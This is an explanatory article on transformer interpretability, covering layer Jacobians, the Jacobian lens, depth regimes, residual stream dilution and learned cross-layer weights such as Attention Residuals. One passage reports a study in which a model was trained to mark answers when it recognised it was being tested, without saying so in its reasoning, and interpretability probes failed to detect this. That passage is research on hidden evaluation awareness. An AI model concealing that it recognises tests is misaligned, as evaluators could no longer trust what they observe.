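Suppose a small change $\delta$, written as a row vector, enters the layer. The layer's contribution changes by $\delta R_l$. The original change also stays in the stream, so the total change after the layer is $\delta + \delta R_l = \delta(I + R_l)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Each further layer multiplies the result by its own factor. The Jacobian from the stream after layer $s$ to the stream after layer $l$ is therefore

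$$J_{s\to l} = \frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_s} = (I+R_{s+1})(I+R_{s+2})\cdots(I+R_l)$$

For layer 1 of a three-layer network, multiplying out the two remaining factors gives

$$(I+R_2)(I+R_3) = I + R_2 + R_3 + R_2R_3$$

Each of these four terms corresponds to one path from layer 1 to the output. The identity is the direct path, $R_2$ and $R_3$ each pass through one later layer, and $R_2R_3$ passes through both. In the toy network, $R_2$ is 0.4 and $R_3$ is 0.2, so the terms are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.08. Multiplying them by layer 1's contribution of 0.5 gives 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04, the same path sizes as before. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) applies this product to language models and links its expansion to the paths that Veit and colleagues described.

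After layer 40 of an 80-layer model, the expansion has $2^{40}$ terms, more than a trillion, which is too many to list. Multiplying the forty factors gives the sum of all the terms, and subtracting the identity from that leaves the sum of the indirect paths.

For a real text, the Jacobian has a separate block for each pair of positions. Attention heads produce the nonzero entries in the blocks that link a position to later ones. The identity matrix appears only in the blocks that link a position to itself, because a layer's vector has no direct route to predictions at later positions.

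The identity term is exact for a change of any size because no layer processes the vector on that path. If the final scale stays frozen, the effect of a layer's contribution along this path equals the layer's term in direct logit attribution. Any error in a linear estimate of the layer's total effect then comes from the indirect paths.

### Sensitivity and use

A Jacobian covers every possible small change to a layer's output at once, while skipping the layer tests only the one vector it wrote. The Jacobian also describes the model in the state it reached during its normal run.

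However, a Jacobian measures sensitivity, which is different from use. A later layer may respond strongly to a direction in which no earlier layer ever writes, and the Jacobian includes this response. Conversely, if a layer adds the same large vector whatever its input, its $R_l$ is zero, although the model may depend heavily on that vector.

Large changes cause further errors in the linear estimate. The estimate is far too small when an attention head is saturated, as in edge attribution patching, and far too large when a head is close to switching. If a head splits its attention evenly between two words, the weight on the first word initially rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit added to its attention score. For an increase of 8 units, the linear estimate is therefore a rise of 200 points, but the true rise is just under 50 because the weight can't exceed 100%.

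Derivatives also don't account for the vector that a layer adds. With pre-layer normalisation, scaling up the residual stream vector at one position by 1% does not change the attention sublayer's input at that position, so the sublayer's derivative in that direction is essentially zero, even though the sublayer may add a large vector.

### Neighbouring layers respond to similar directions

Aubry and colleagues used layer Jacobians to test whether different layers do similar things. They examined more than 30 trained language models and left the identity out of each Jacobian, so they compared only the layers' own responses.

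Their method relies on the singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix as a list of input directions, each with an output direction and a stretch factor. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors. To compare two layers, they express the first layer's Jacobian in terms of the second layer's top $K$ input and output directions. If the layers share these directions, the resulting table $A$ has the first layer's stretch factors $s_1, \dots, s_K$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $S$ for the diagonal matrix of those factors, the coupling score is

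$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\lVert A - S\rVert_F}{s_1 + \dots + s_K}$$

On a prompt about the capital of France, the tables for layers 9 to 16 of a trained model had a clear diagonal. In an untrained model, a diagonal appeared only when a layer was compared with itself. In the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling rose throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Average coupling also correlated with benchmark scores across models ($R^2 = 0.80$), more strongly than parameter count, layer count or stream width did.

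The score is hard to interpret on its own because unrelated layers don't score zero. If two layers share no directions, $A$ is zero, but the score is still 0.68 with ten equal stretch factors. The score also depends on how evenly the stretch factors are spread, so a difference between two models may not come from the directions alone. The diagonals in the tables, and their absence before training, are better evidence that the layers share directions.

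Coupling between neighbouring layers means that they respond to similar changes in similar ways. Two layers doing the same job independently would also be coupled, so coupling does not show that one layer uses the other's output. In this respect, trained models are somewhat like the chain of identical layers, in which the direct share rises with depth even though no layer specialises.

Aubry and colleagues also suggest that coupling could explain why the stream grows exponentially with depth in most of the models. They multiply the stream itself by each layer's factor, as if the Jacobian determined everything the layer adds. This can only be a rough model, because attention's output does not depend on the length of the stream it reads. They also assume that a layer's input and output directions coincide, which later measurements cast doubt on.

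### How a small change passes through a layer

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) report those measurements in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They analysed the full factor $I + R_l$ for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For OLMo, they also examined the untrained model and a checkpoint from partway through training, so they could separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

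One of Fernando and Guitchounts's measures, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the corresponding output directions. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29 (counting from 0). They describe the earlier layers as rotating a small change into new directions and the later layers as acting almost symmetrically. The other two models showed the same trend.

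| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The near-symmetry of late layers comes from the identity. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed it, the self-alignment of $R_l$ alone stayed below about 0.20 throughout Llama. The size of $R_l$ relative to the whole factor, however, fell with depth from 0.963 to 0.518. If $R_l$ is unrelated to the identity, a layer's typical response to a small random change is about 3.6 times as long as the change near the start of the network and about 0.6 times as long near the end.

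Late layers therefore still respond to their input, but the direct route carries more of each small change. This agrees with the influence matrix for Llama 3.1 70B, and the method doesn't require skipping any layers. Because it measures one layer at a time, the result can't be due to late layers having fewer layers after them. It might be due to the growth of the residual stream, because pre-layer normalisation divides the stream by its size, so a change of fixed length affects a layer less once the stream has grown.

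Before training, OLMo's middle and late layers were already nearly symmetric. Training lowered self-alignment much more in the early and middle layers than in the late ones, so the difference between the two halves arose largely because the earlier layers changed. This is also evidence against the idea that late layers learn to leave the stream unchanged.

Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues at every depth come in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. This is only weak evidence that the model learned this structure, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers would have only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, with almost 99% in complex pairs.

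### What remains of a change after many layers

Multiplying the factors from one layer to the end shows what happens to a small change over the rest of the network. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise each product by its effective rank, the approximate number of output directions that contain most of the result:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole network. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers. In OLMo, it was about 326 for the whole network before training and 42 afterwards. The OLMo calculation kept only the 512 largest stretch factors, so 326 is probably too low, and training may have reduced the effective rank by more than the calculated drop.

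Splitting each layer's factor into two parts helps identify the cause of the narrowing. One part contains the eigenvalues, and the other passes changes from one direction to another without a return path. Removing the second part raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama and by similar ratios in the other two models. The narrowing therefore depends mostly on how layers pass changes between directions.

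A low effective rank means that the product stretches a few directions much more than the rest. If a product stretches one direction tenfold and neither stretches nor shrinks nine others, its effective rank is only 1.6, although all ten pass through. The measure therefore does not support the paper's interpretation of effective rank as an upper limit on how many independent features can pass from the embedding to the logits.

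Two choices in the method also limit these results. First, the calculation sends the last token's stream through each layer with no other tokens present, so every head puts all its attention on that token, whatever it attended to in the full text. The Jacobians are exact for this isolated token, but they omit the routes between positions and any change in where a head attends. Second, the eigenvalues and self-alignment come from Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages. Averaging cancels responses that point in different directions on different texts, so the averages may understate how strongly late layers respond to each text.

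Fernando and Guitchounts compared each layer's top output directions with the next layer's top input directions. In Llama, the match was at chance level except for a small peak at the last layer. Neighbouring layers may still depend on each other, because they can communicate through weaker directions, and Kim and Lim's experiments found strong dependence between neighbours. In OLMo, removing the identity revealed a match of 3.8 times the chance level, with a peak in layers 6 to 14 that was absent before training.

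### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian for a single prompt mixes what a vector usually does with what it happens to do in that text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, isolate the first by averaging over many prompts. They worked at Anthropic, mostly with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they took the derivative of the final stream at a position $t'$ with respect to the layer's stream at position $t$, where $t'$ is either the same position or a later one. They then averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text:

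$$\bar J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this matrix in place of all the layers after $l$:

$$\mathrm{Jlens}_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l\,\bar J_l)\,W_U\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the current stream would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. If $\bar J_l$ is the identity, the formula gives the logit lens, which keeps only the direct path. The J-lens adds a linear average of the indirect paths, including those through attention to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, by contrast, often skipped the intermediate steps of a calculation and gave the answer.

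In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", and later "seven". In the final layers, it gave the next piece of the word being copied. The middle layers therefore contained the steps of a calculation unrelated to the next token.

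Like the logit lens, the J-lens decodes everything accumulated in the residual stream so far, so its readouts can't be attributed to a single layer. Multiplying one layer's contribution by $\bar J_l$ would estimate that contribution's average total effect on the final stream at the current and later token positions, but the findings about depth come from decoding the whole stream.

### Three depth regimes

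Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three ranges of layers, with depth given as a percentage. They call the middle range a workspace, after a theory of how information becomes available to conscious thought in humans.

| Depth | Typical readout | Match with the model's next token | Persistence across nearby positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 38% | Mostly uninterpretable | Near zero | Near chance |
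| About 38% to 92% | Concepts related to the text or task | Low, rising slowly | High |
| Above about 92% | The next token | Rises steeply | Falls back towards chance |

As with the logit lens, some agreement with the model's own prediction is inevitable in the last layers. It is more informative that this agreement appears so late, after a long middle range with different content. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the upper boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition of it. The changes are also more gradual in some models, and sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

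The early range is harder to explain. The early layers may contain no concepts in a form the model could put into words, or the J-lens may fail to detect them. The second explanation is plausible because an early layer's averaged Jacobian has to approximate almost the entire network. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the early layers the J-lens vectors, the directions that raise each token's average score, lie in a small part of the stream, which would make tokens hard to distinguish with the lens. Fernando and Guitchounts found a similar narrowing in other models when they multiplied the Jacobians of many layers.

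To check the boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions and measured whether the stream at each layer was closer to its usual state for one country or the other. In early layers, the stream followed the mixture roughly in proportion. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one of the two states and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This is evidence that the model itself changes at that depth, although it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no concepts.

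### How later layers use the middle range

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. The removal barely affected classification and multiple-choice questions, and it changed predictions on ordinary text much less than answers to the two-step questions. This is consistent with the vectors in the middle range mostly providing input to later computations. If they mainly determined the next token, removing them should have damaged ordinary prediction.

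They also tested whether the effect depends on these particular directions. They told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, then swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping the J-lens vectors brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split a more general representation of each concept into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder rescaled to the same size. As in the experiments on layer relevance, a vector's size was a poor guide to its influence.

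*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes another test from the same research. Swapping "France" for "China" in the middle range of layers changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, so several later computations could use the same vector. The model gave the right answer for the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Later layers often used the vectors as predicted, but even the stronger swap failed in almost half the trials.

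### Connections to the weights

To test whether the model's weights amplify J-lens vectors more than other directions, Gurnee and colleagues fed individual vectors into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of the output relative to that for random directions. For J-lens vectors, the ratio was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For the control vectors, which were the directions in which individual neurons of the preceding MLP write, it stayed near 1 throughout. The researchers also tested features from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that splits the stream into learned features). The features most closely aligned with the J-lens had the largest ratios, while the least aligned half stayed near 1.

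Part of this result follows from how the vectors are defined. J-lens vectors are directions with a large average effect on the output, and some of that effect passes through the next MLP. They should therefore produce a larger response there than arbitrary directions. The measurement also uses each vector alone, without the rest of the stream, and Gurnee and colleagues call it a first approximation.

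Researchers looked for attention heads that strongly copy J-lens vectors from one position to another while keeping them distinguishable. The best 1% of heads in the middle range did this much better than heads selected in the same way for control directions. One control rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which preserved the angles between them but broke their relation to the model's weights.

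Gurnee and colleagues then disabled the selected heads and compared the results with those for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Measurement | Selected heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that remained, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |

In a separate test, the researchers inserted a concept into the stream and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Disabling the selected heads reduced how often the model named the concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. The heads therefore matter more for carrying concepts to later positions than for predicting the next token, which is further evidence of an indirect route.

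Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens vectors connect unusually broadly to weights in earlier layers, as well as to the weights that read them. In an analysis of individual MLP neurons, the vectors likewise had stronger and more widespread connections than other directions did.

### Limits of the lens and tests on open models

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it works poorly for concepts without a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues add that a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the concepts to one another. Some readouts also make no sense to readers, and the researchers don't know whether noise in the averaging is the cause.

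Another, more basic problem is that averaging captures what a vector usually does and can miss uses that depend on context. If a vector raises the logit of "Paris" in half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount in the others, its average derivative is zero, even though later layers respond to it every time. The lens is also linear, so it has the same problems with saturation and switching attention as any other derivative. Gurnee and colleagues found broadly the same results when they froze the attention patterns, counted only effects at the present position, or changed the number of prompts. These checks make it less likely that one arbitrary choice produced the results, but every version still estimates effects from small changes.

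Neuronpedia provides J-lens readouts for open models, and *J-Space* includes a small independent reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top token at layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This order is consistent with the middle layers representing the animal before the final layers produce the answer, but one prompt isn't enough to locate the boundaries between these ranges in this model.

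Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report a negative result for the lens on Qwen3.5-27B. They trained the model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether 22 J-lens readouts, based on words about testing and deployment, could predict the sign from the stream before the model produced it. None did so reliably, and two other families of methods also failed.

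The experiment doesn't test the three depth ranges, because Donnelly and colleagues took the middle range from the earlier work and averaged their readouts over it. They also built the lens on the original model and applied it to the retrained model, so it may have fitted the retrained model less well. Still, the result shows that information can affect a model's later output without reliably appearing among the words researchers expect to find in the middle layers.

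## How far back later layers read

A layer's output stays in the residual stream, so layer 80 of a large model can in principle read what layer 1 wrote. But that output makes up a smaller share of the growing total at each later layer. If layers mostly use what the layers just before them wrote, an early layer influences a late one mainly through the layers in between.

### Why an early contribution fades

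Because each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream, the contribution of layer $s$ reaches layer $l$, apart from the learned gains, with a relative length of

$$\frac{\lVert c_s\rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert}$$

The numerator is fixed once layer $s$ has run, while the denominator usually grows with depth. How quickly the contribution fades depends on how the stream grows.

Suppose first that all contributions are equally long and point in unrelated directions, so the stream's length grows as the square root of the number of layers. Each contribution is then $1/\sqrt{40}$, or about 16%, of the stream's length after 40 layers and about 11% after 80. At layer 80, the vectors from layers 1 and 79 are both about 11% of the stream's length, so this kind of fading does not favour recent layers.

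Now suppose that the stream grows by 5% per layer. A vector of length 5 in a stream of length 100 starts at 5%. After 30 layers the stream is $100 \times 1.05^{30} \approx 432$ long, and the vector's relative length is about 1.2%. It halves roughly every 14 layers. Here recent layers do have an advantage, because contributions have to get longer to keep the growth going. (Vectors of length 5 produce 5% growth only if they point along the stream. At right angles to it, the first would have to be 32 long, and it would still make up 7% of the stream after 30 layers.)

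In real models, the residual stream seems to grow faster than the square root of depth. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, Moonshot AI, 2026) describes growth in proportion to depth. In the team's 27-layer baseline model, later layers write larger vectors, and the team says this is the only way they can stay influential in a growing stream. Csordás and colleagues found fairly steady relative norms in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, which would fit exponential growth.

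A later layer can still amplify a vector of small relative length, as in the snowball effect, but other content along the same direction can obscure it. If the rest of the content in a 4,096-entry stream is random, its component along any given direction is typically 1/64 of its length, or 1.6%. In the second example, the vector from 30 layers back has a relative length of only 1.2%, which is weaker than this background. In the first example, the vector is still about seven times as strong as the background at layer 80. A trained model can also keep a direction free of other content, so even a very faint vector along it remains readable.

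In *DeepCrossAttention*, Heddes, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this dilution hinders learning. They trained a network of ten linear layers to reproduce its input, a vector of 100 random numbers. Each layer could write in only three directions. With ordinary residual connections, the network still made errors after about 100,000 examples. With a learned weight on each earlier output, it reached a very small error with a hundredth of the data. The ordinary network could have solved the task perfectly if every layer had added nothing, because the input would have passed through unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that equal weights can make a solution harder to find in training, but not that they destroy the information.

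### Short paths in residual networks

In 2016, work on image networks by Veit and colleagues suggested that depth matters less than it appears to. In their 54-module network, the number of paths from input to output that pass through exactly $x$ modules is the binomial coefficient $\binom{54}{x}$, so more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 modules.

To find out which path lengths matter in training, they sent gradients backwards along single paths. For a path of length $k$, the gradient passed through $k$ randomly chosen modules and took the skip connection around all the others. Its size fell roughly exponentially with $k$. They then multiplied the typical gradient for each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

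They then trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 modules active in each batch, so that path lengths centred on about 11.5 modules. Its error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%. Short paths also explain why the original network tolerated the removal of several modules at once. Removing ten leaves intact 34% of the paths of length 5, 1.5% of those of length 17 and only 0.035% of those of length 27. Error rose only slightly with up to ten modules removed, but had risen sharply by twenty.

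These results describe a network as a large collection of shallow ones. The evidence is indirect, though, because gradients measure sensitivity and not use.

If the same description holds for transformers, layers must be able to use contributions from much earlier in the network. A path through 5 of 54 modules skips the other 49, an average of about eight in each of the six gaps before, between and after the five modules. After every gap except the last, which leads directly to the output, a module must use something written well before it. If each layer could use only the contribution just before it, information from the embedding would reach a late layer only by passing through all the layers in between. Short reading distances would therefore be evidence against the shallow-path description.

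### Cutting off distant layers in GPT-2 XL

An informal experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, measured how far back layers read by giving each layer only the sum of what the previous $k$ layers had added. The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ at which the model still works essentially as before.

At the shortest horizons, the loss was almost 9, not far below the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. It fell smoothly toward the ordinary model's 3.14 as the horizon grew, most steeply between about 10 and 25 layers. The experimenter interpreted the curve as importance declining roughly exponentially with distance. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, seemed too shallow to have a horizon.

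The curve is confounded because the test affects fewer layers as the horizon grows. A horizon of $k$ has no effect on the first $k$ layers, because they have no contributions from further back to lose. The 48 layers form 1,128 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and a horizon of $k$ cuts $(48-k)(47-k)/2$ of them.

| Horizon | Pairs cut | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,081 | 96% |
| 10 | 703 | 62% |
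| 25 | 253 | 22% |
| 40 | 28 | 2% |

The loss would fall with longer horizons even if every connection mattered equally, because longer horizons restore more connections. The flattening beyond 25 is particularly hard to interpret, because few connections are left to restore. One remedy is to test horizons of up to 20 layers and apply them only from layer 20 onwards, so that every horizon affects the same number of layers. This would not measure how far back the earlier layers read.

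Truncation also zero-ablates many layers at once, and normalisation then enlarges whatever remains. Some of the damage at short horizons probably comes from the unfamiliar inputs this produces, so truncation would overstate how much the model depends on distant layers.

A transformer with a short horizon can still have short paths. With a horizon of 10, information from the embedding can reach layer 48 through layers 10, 20, 30 and 40, a path of five layers. With a horizon of 25, one intermediate layer is enough. Veit and colleagues' most important paths had 5 to 17 modules, so a transformer with a horizon of 10 could still work mostly through paths of similar length. The GPT-2 XL result is evidence only against the most extreme version of their description, in which late layers work almost directly from the input.

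### Learning how much to read from each layer

An ordinary transformer with pre-layer normalisation sums all earlier contributions with equal weight, as *Depth Memory* (2026) points out. Some newer architectures use learned weights instead, and these show how much each layer of the trained model takes from each earlier one.

Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, inserted a weighted sum after every layer. If $X_j$ is the output of layer $j$ and $X_0$ the embedding, the next layer receives

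$$Y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}\,X_j$$

Each weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ is a single learned number that can be negative and is the same for every text. Each $X_j$ is the whole stream after layer $j$, so it includes what earlier layers added. For example, if the first weighted sum leaves the stream unchanged and the second gives weight 1 to $X_2$ and 0.5 to $X_1$, layer 3 receives $1.5h_0 + 1.5c_1 + c_2$. The weight on $X_1$ increases the amount of the embedding $h_0$ as well as layer 1's contribution $c_1$.

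Attention Residuals uses the separate contributions instead. The method treats the attention and MLP sublayers as separate units. With $v_0$ for the embedding and $v_i$ for what sublayer $i$ produces, the input to sublayer $l$ is

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(w_l\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

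This is the attention mechanism applied to depth instead of to positions in the text. The vector $w_l$ is a learned query that is fixed after training, but the weights vary from token to token because they also depend on the contributions, which differ for each token. If three sources have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Every query starts at zero, which makes all the weights equal initially, so any preference for particular layers develops during training.

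Storing every contribution takes a lot of memory in a large model. A version called Block AttnRes uses less memory by adding up the contributions within each group of consecutive sublayers and applying the weights to these sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses groups of eight sublayers, or four layers. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model with around a trillion parameters, also uses Attention Residuals.

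Block AttnRes also changes how a layer's output reaches the logits directly. Its output layer takes a weighted combination of the groups, so each contribution is multiplied by its group's weight. Direct logit attribution on such a model has to include this factor, which is always 1 in an ordinary transformer.

### Neighbours, the embedding and a few distant layers

In all the published weights, layers give large weights to their immediate predecessors and to the embedding. Heddes and colleagues found the same pattern in their models and used it to save memory, giving separate weights only to the input and the last few layers and adding up everything in between.

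In DenseFormer models with 48 and 72 layers, the weights on the embedding were positive in early layers and negative in late ones. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that the late layers are removing the current token from the stream to predict the next one. A group of layers near the end of the network also gave high weights to all the others in the group. The patterns were very similar at both depths and across three training runs.

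The Kimi Team published the weights that each sublayer gives to earlier outputs in a 16-layer model with 32 sublayers, averaged over tokens. Most sublayers gave the highest weight to the output immediately before them. MLPs concentrated their weight on recent outputs, while attention sublayers spread theirs more widely and gave more to the embedding. However, layer 4 gave substantial weight to some of the earliest sources, and in the block version, layers 15 and 16 drew on distant groups. The local influence maps for Llama also showed a few strong links between distant layers.

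Both groups tested whether the distant connections matter by training models without them.

| Model and measure | Ordinary transformer | Recent outputs and embedding only | All earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFormer, 48 layers, perplexity | 18.61 | 18.28 (last 4 layers) | 17.84 |
| Attention Residuals, 16 layers, loss | 1.766 | 1.764 (last 8 sublayers) | 1.737 |

Recent outputs and the embedding provided about 43% of DenseFormer's improvement but only 7% of Attention Residuals' improvement. This is probably because DenseFormer's recent outputs are running totals, which still contain everything added earlier. In the restricted version of Attention Residuals, a contribution disappears after eight sublayers unless a later sublayer has passed it on.

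The restricted model therefore has a real horizon of only four layers, apart from its access to the embedding. It still performed slightly better than the ordinary transformer, in which every layer can read all earlier outputs. A model trained with a short horizon can evidently learn to pass on what it needs, although the learned weights within the window may also have helped. GPT-2 XL's collapse at short horizons therefore shows what that model had come to rely on, but is little evidence of what transformers need in general. Access to distant contributions is still useful when a layer can select them, as the gap between 1.764 and 1.737 shows.

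Selection also seems to make extra depth more useful. The Kimi Team compared 25 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads, keeping the computing budget and number of active parameters fixed. The best model with Attention Residuals was deeper and narrower than the best ordinary one: its stream width was about 45 times its number of layers, instead of 60 times. This suggests that ordinary transformers don't make full use of their depth, at least at this small scale of about 230 million active parameters.

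### Why a large weight does not prove use

A weight tells us how much of a vector a layer receives, but the layer's own matrices may then ignore the vector's direction.

The weights in Attention Residuals also don't reflect the vectors' sizes. The formula normalises each vector to calculate its weight, but then adds the original vector scaled by that weight. A vector of length 10 with a weight of 0.1 contributes as much as one of length 2 with a weight of 0.5. Maps of the weights alone can therefore understate the contribution of layers with large outputs.

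Most of the connections in DenseFormer have weights close to zero, but a trained model can still depend on them. When Pagliardini and colleagues removed the smallest weights from a trained model, perplexity rose sharply once they had removed more than about 15%, possibly because many small terms add up. Training can still find a good solution without most of the connections. Models trained from the start with 95% of them missing, in a regular pattern that kept some distant ones, reached a perplexity of 17.87, almost the same as the full version's 17.84.

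What a weight means also depends on what it multiplies. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) compared two designs in a 28-layer model. The largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers when layers weighted running totals, but stayed around 0.6 when they weighted the changes that individual layers had made. They describe the first pattern as close to uniform and conclude that running totals are too similar for a layer to select between them. However, a uniform weight across 28 sources would be below 0.04, so a weight of 0.2 still clearly favors one source.

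They present the first design as a reimplementation of Attention Residuals, but the Kimi Team's formula uses separate contributions, so the low weights are not evidence about the original method. The higher figure comes from the second design, which adds its selection to an ordinary residual stream that already contains every contribution with a weight of 1. A selection weight of 0.6 raises the total for that contribution to 1.6, while the others keep at least 1. The layer's input is therefore much closer to an even mixture than a map of the selection weights suggests.

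Large weights can cancel when they have opposite signs. In *DAGFormer* (Yang, Hao and Zhai, 2026), a small separate network takes the text as input and sets weights for each attention head's queries, keys and values, and for the stream passed to the next layer. Each layer's output is again a running total that includes what earlier layers added. If a head's weights are +1 for the output of layer 12 and −1 for that of layer 11, the head receives roughly what layer 12 added, but a weight map would show it reading heavily from both layers.

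A single weight per layer can also hide differences between parts of the stream. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) divided the stream's entries into groups and gave each group its own weights. In their 1-billion-parameter model, some weights differed from the average across groups by up to 0.28, compared with at most 0.067 for random queries of the same length. The differences were similar on a separate set of texts, so they were not just noise. Eight groups gave a slightly lower loss than one (2.754 compared with 2.759), but sixteen raised it to 2.825. The Kimi Team had also found a higher loss with sixteen groups and concluded that a layer's output is relevant or irrelevant as a whole. Luo, Cai and Hu's results suggest that sixteen groups were too many and that this conclusion was too strong.

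The direct way to test whether a later layer's output depends on an earlier layer's is to set one weight between them to zero in a trained model and measure the change in the next layer's contribution and in the prediction. This would be like path patching for a learned connection, and choosing a replacement would raise the same difficulties.

### What the weights say about ordinary transformers

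The learned weights on earlier layers' outputs come from models in which each layer can read those outputs selectively, and such models may organise their computation differently from ordinary transformers. If layer 30 can read the embedding or layer 3's output directly, the layers in between don't need to preserve it. In an ordinary transformer, that information has to stay readable within a single running sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far, or a later layer has to write it again.

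Pagliardini and colleagues found that in the 48-layer DenseFormer, the vector passed from layer to layer stayed similar to the current token's embedding until near the end. In a standard transformer, the similarity dropped very early and stayed low. A map of DenseFormer's weights would therefore be a poor guide to when a standard transformer stops relying on the embedding.

In the Kimi Team's 27-layer comparison, the ordinary model's outputs grew larger with depth, while the Block AttnRes model's outputs grew within each group of sublayers and fell back at the start of the next. A late layer in the Block AttnRes model doesn't need a large output to have an effect. Measurements of relative norm or of influence between layers could therefore give quite different results in the two models, even if their layers performed similar computations.

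A model converted from an existing one is closer to an ordinary transformer, because it started as one. Luo and colleagues converted Qwen3-0.6B by adding their selection to the existing stream and training for another 20,000 steps. The converted model had a lower validation loss than one that received the same further training without the change. Its learned selection weights are evidence of which earlier contributions a trained transformer benefits from receiving more strongly. They don't show which contributions the original model was using, because the rest of the network was also training.

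## Whether layers refine the same estimate step by step

A layer may use the earlier outputs it reads to compute a new feature or to make a small correction to an existing estimate. According to the iterative refinement hypothesis, it does the latter. The hypothesis comes from research on residual image networks in 2016 and 2017, and researchers later applied it to transformers.

### The hypothesis in image networks

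Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that residual networks do not fit the view, common at the time, that each layer of a deep network computes new and more abstract features from the previous layer's features. If every layer depended on new features from the layer before, removing any layer should ruin the network. Veit and colleagues had found that removing a single layer from a residual network usually did little damage. In a 15-layer image network without skip connections, however, removing any layer raised the error to around 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

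Greff and colleagues proposed that layers work in groups. The first layer of a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the others improve it without changing what each feature represents. Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after layer $k$ of the group, and $A_i$ the value that it converges to. The condition is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

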